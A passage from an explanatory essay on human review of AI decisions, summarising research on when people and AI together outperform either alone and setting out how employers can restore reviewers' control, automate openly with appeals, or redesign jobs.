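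The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people were better, the combination outperformed both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI alone by 0.54. One set of experiments in the review used the same procedure for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI.

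People and AI together did worse than the better of the two working alone in tasks where people chose among fixed options, which is what most reviewers in nominal roles do. In tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, the combination did slightly better on average, but the difference could have been due to chance. Explaining the AI's answers or showing its confidence level had no clear effect.

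These averages do not settle whether a particular job is worth keeping. The results varied greatly, and many came from short laboratory tasks in which people could not phone an applicant or visit a business. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023, they found no overall gain or loss.

*AutoAnalysis* (October 2026), a much larger update from the same group, found that people working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 across 1,955 comparisons. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.35. That loss is larger than in 2024, but the margins of error overlap, so combinations have not necessarily got worse.

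Other results are more encouraging. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the studies in the 2024 review and found that most had not told people whether their decisions were right. Results were somewhat better in the studies that had. Explanations were associated with gains when people also got this feedback, and with losses when they did not. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who managed stock with a language model scored about 10% higher than whichever did better alone, people or the model.

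An employer can find out whether its reviewers improve on the AI by recording their judgements before showing them the AI's answer, then comparing how well the reviewers alone, the AI alone and the two together do on the same cases.

### What to do when a role fails the tests

An employer that finds a nominal role can restore the worker's control, automate the decision openly or redesign the job.

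The case for restoring control is strongest when the worker has information the system lacks, or could easily get it. The remedy depends on which measurement was poor. For example, a reviewer with no time needs fewer cases, and one who fears losing her bonus needs a different target. In TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*, the consultant Dan Leiva says that people must be able to object "without penalty", or nobody will.

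Giving every case a full review may take too much time. At ten minutes each, 1,000 cases take 167 hours. Suppose the employer can identify 100 doubtful cases that contain 30 of the system's 50 errors. A reviewer who catches 80% of those corrects 24 errors in about 17 hours. If she spent the same 17 hours on all 1,000 cases, she would have one minute for each and would have to catch nearly half of the errors to do as well. She should also review a random sample of the other 900, in case the selection misses a type of error. The employer should not claim that she decided cases she never saw.

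Reviewers who control decisions can also make them worse, through favouritism or misplaced confidence, so the employer should keep checking whether their overrides are right.

If the worker adds nothing even with enough time and evidence, automating the decision openly is more honest. Douer and Meyer warn that as systems become more capable, people may be included only to satisfy regulators. Calling such people responsible can expose them to unfair legal liability and self-blame. Open automation removes their names from decisions they did not make. It can also help the people the decisions affect, since some legal rights to an explanation or a human review apply only when no person took a meaningful part. Open automation is not an option where the law requires a professional to decide, as with many health-insurance refusals.

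People affected by an automated decision need a way to appeal to someone who can hear new evidence and change the result. Like any other reviewer, that person needs time, information and freedom from penalties. Suppose all 50 of the system's errors are wrongful refusals, 20% of them are appealed and 90% of those appeals succeed. Appeals then correct nine errors and leave 41, compared with the 56 left by Reviewer A and the 30 left by Reviewer B.

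Appeals catch fewer mistakes when fewer people use them, and people have little reason to appeal against a mistake in their own favour. An employer that automates openly should also have experts check a random sample of unchallenged decisions. Without these checks, it saves the reviewer's salary but relies on the public to find its mistakes.

Redesigning the job makes sense when the worker's knowledge is more useful for other work than for approving the system's recommendations. Herrmann (2026), in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, draws on research into what makes work satisfying and productive to argue that people should have complete tasks, which include preparation, planning, execution and control, rather than only marginal ones. For example, a credit officer could stop signing every loan and take full charge of applicants with little data on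 record. She would interview them, decide whether to lend, monitor the loans, and report recurring errors to the people who maintain the scorecard.

There is still little evidence that a planned division of work improves performance. Only three of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI beforehand. On average, the combinations did better than either alone, but the result was far too uncertain to rule out a loss in performance.

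The bank would also have to let new credit officers practise on ordinary loans, even though the scorecard could decide them faster. Otherwise, like the clerks who took over British bank branches, they would have little chance to learn.

The redesigned job might also need fewer officers. *The Future Is Rosie?* (Riek and Irani, 2025) disputes the common claim that augmenting workers instead of automating their jobs will prevent displacement. If 50 credit officers sign loans and only 10 are needed to interview applicants, those 10 may get better jobs, but the other 40 will need different work or severance pay.
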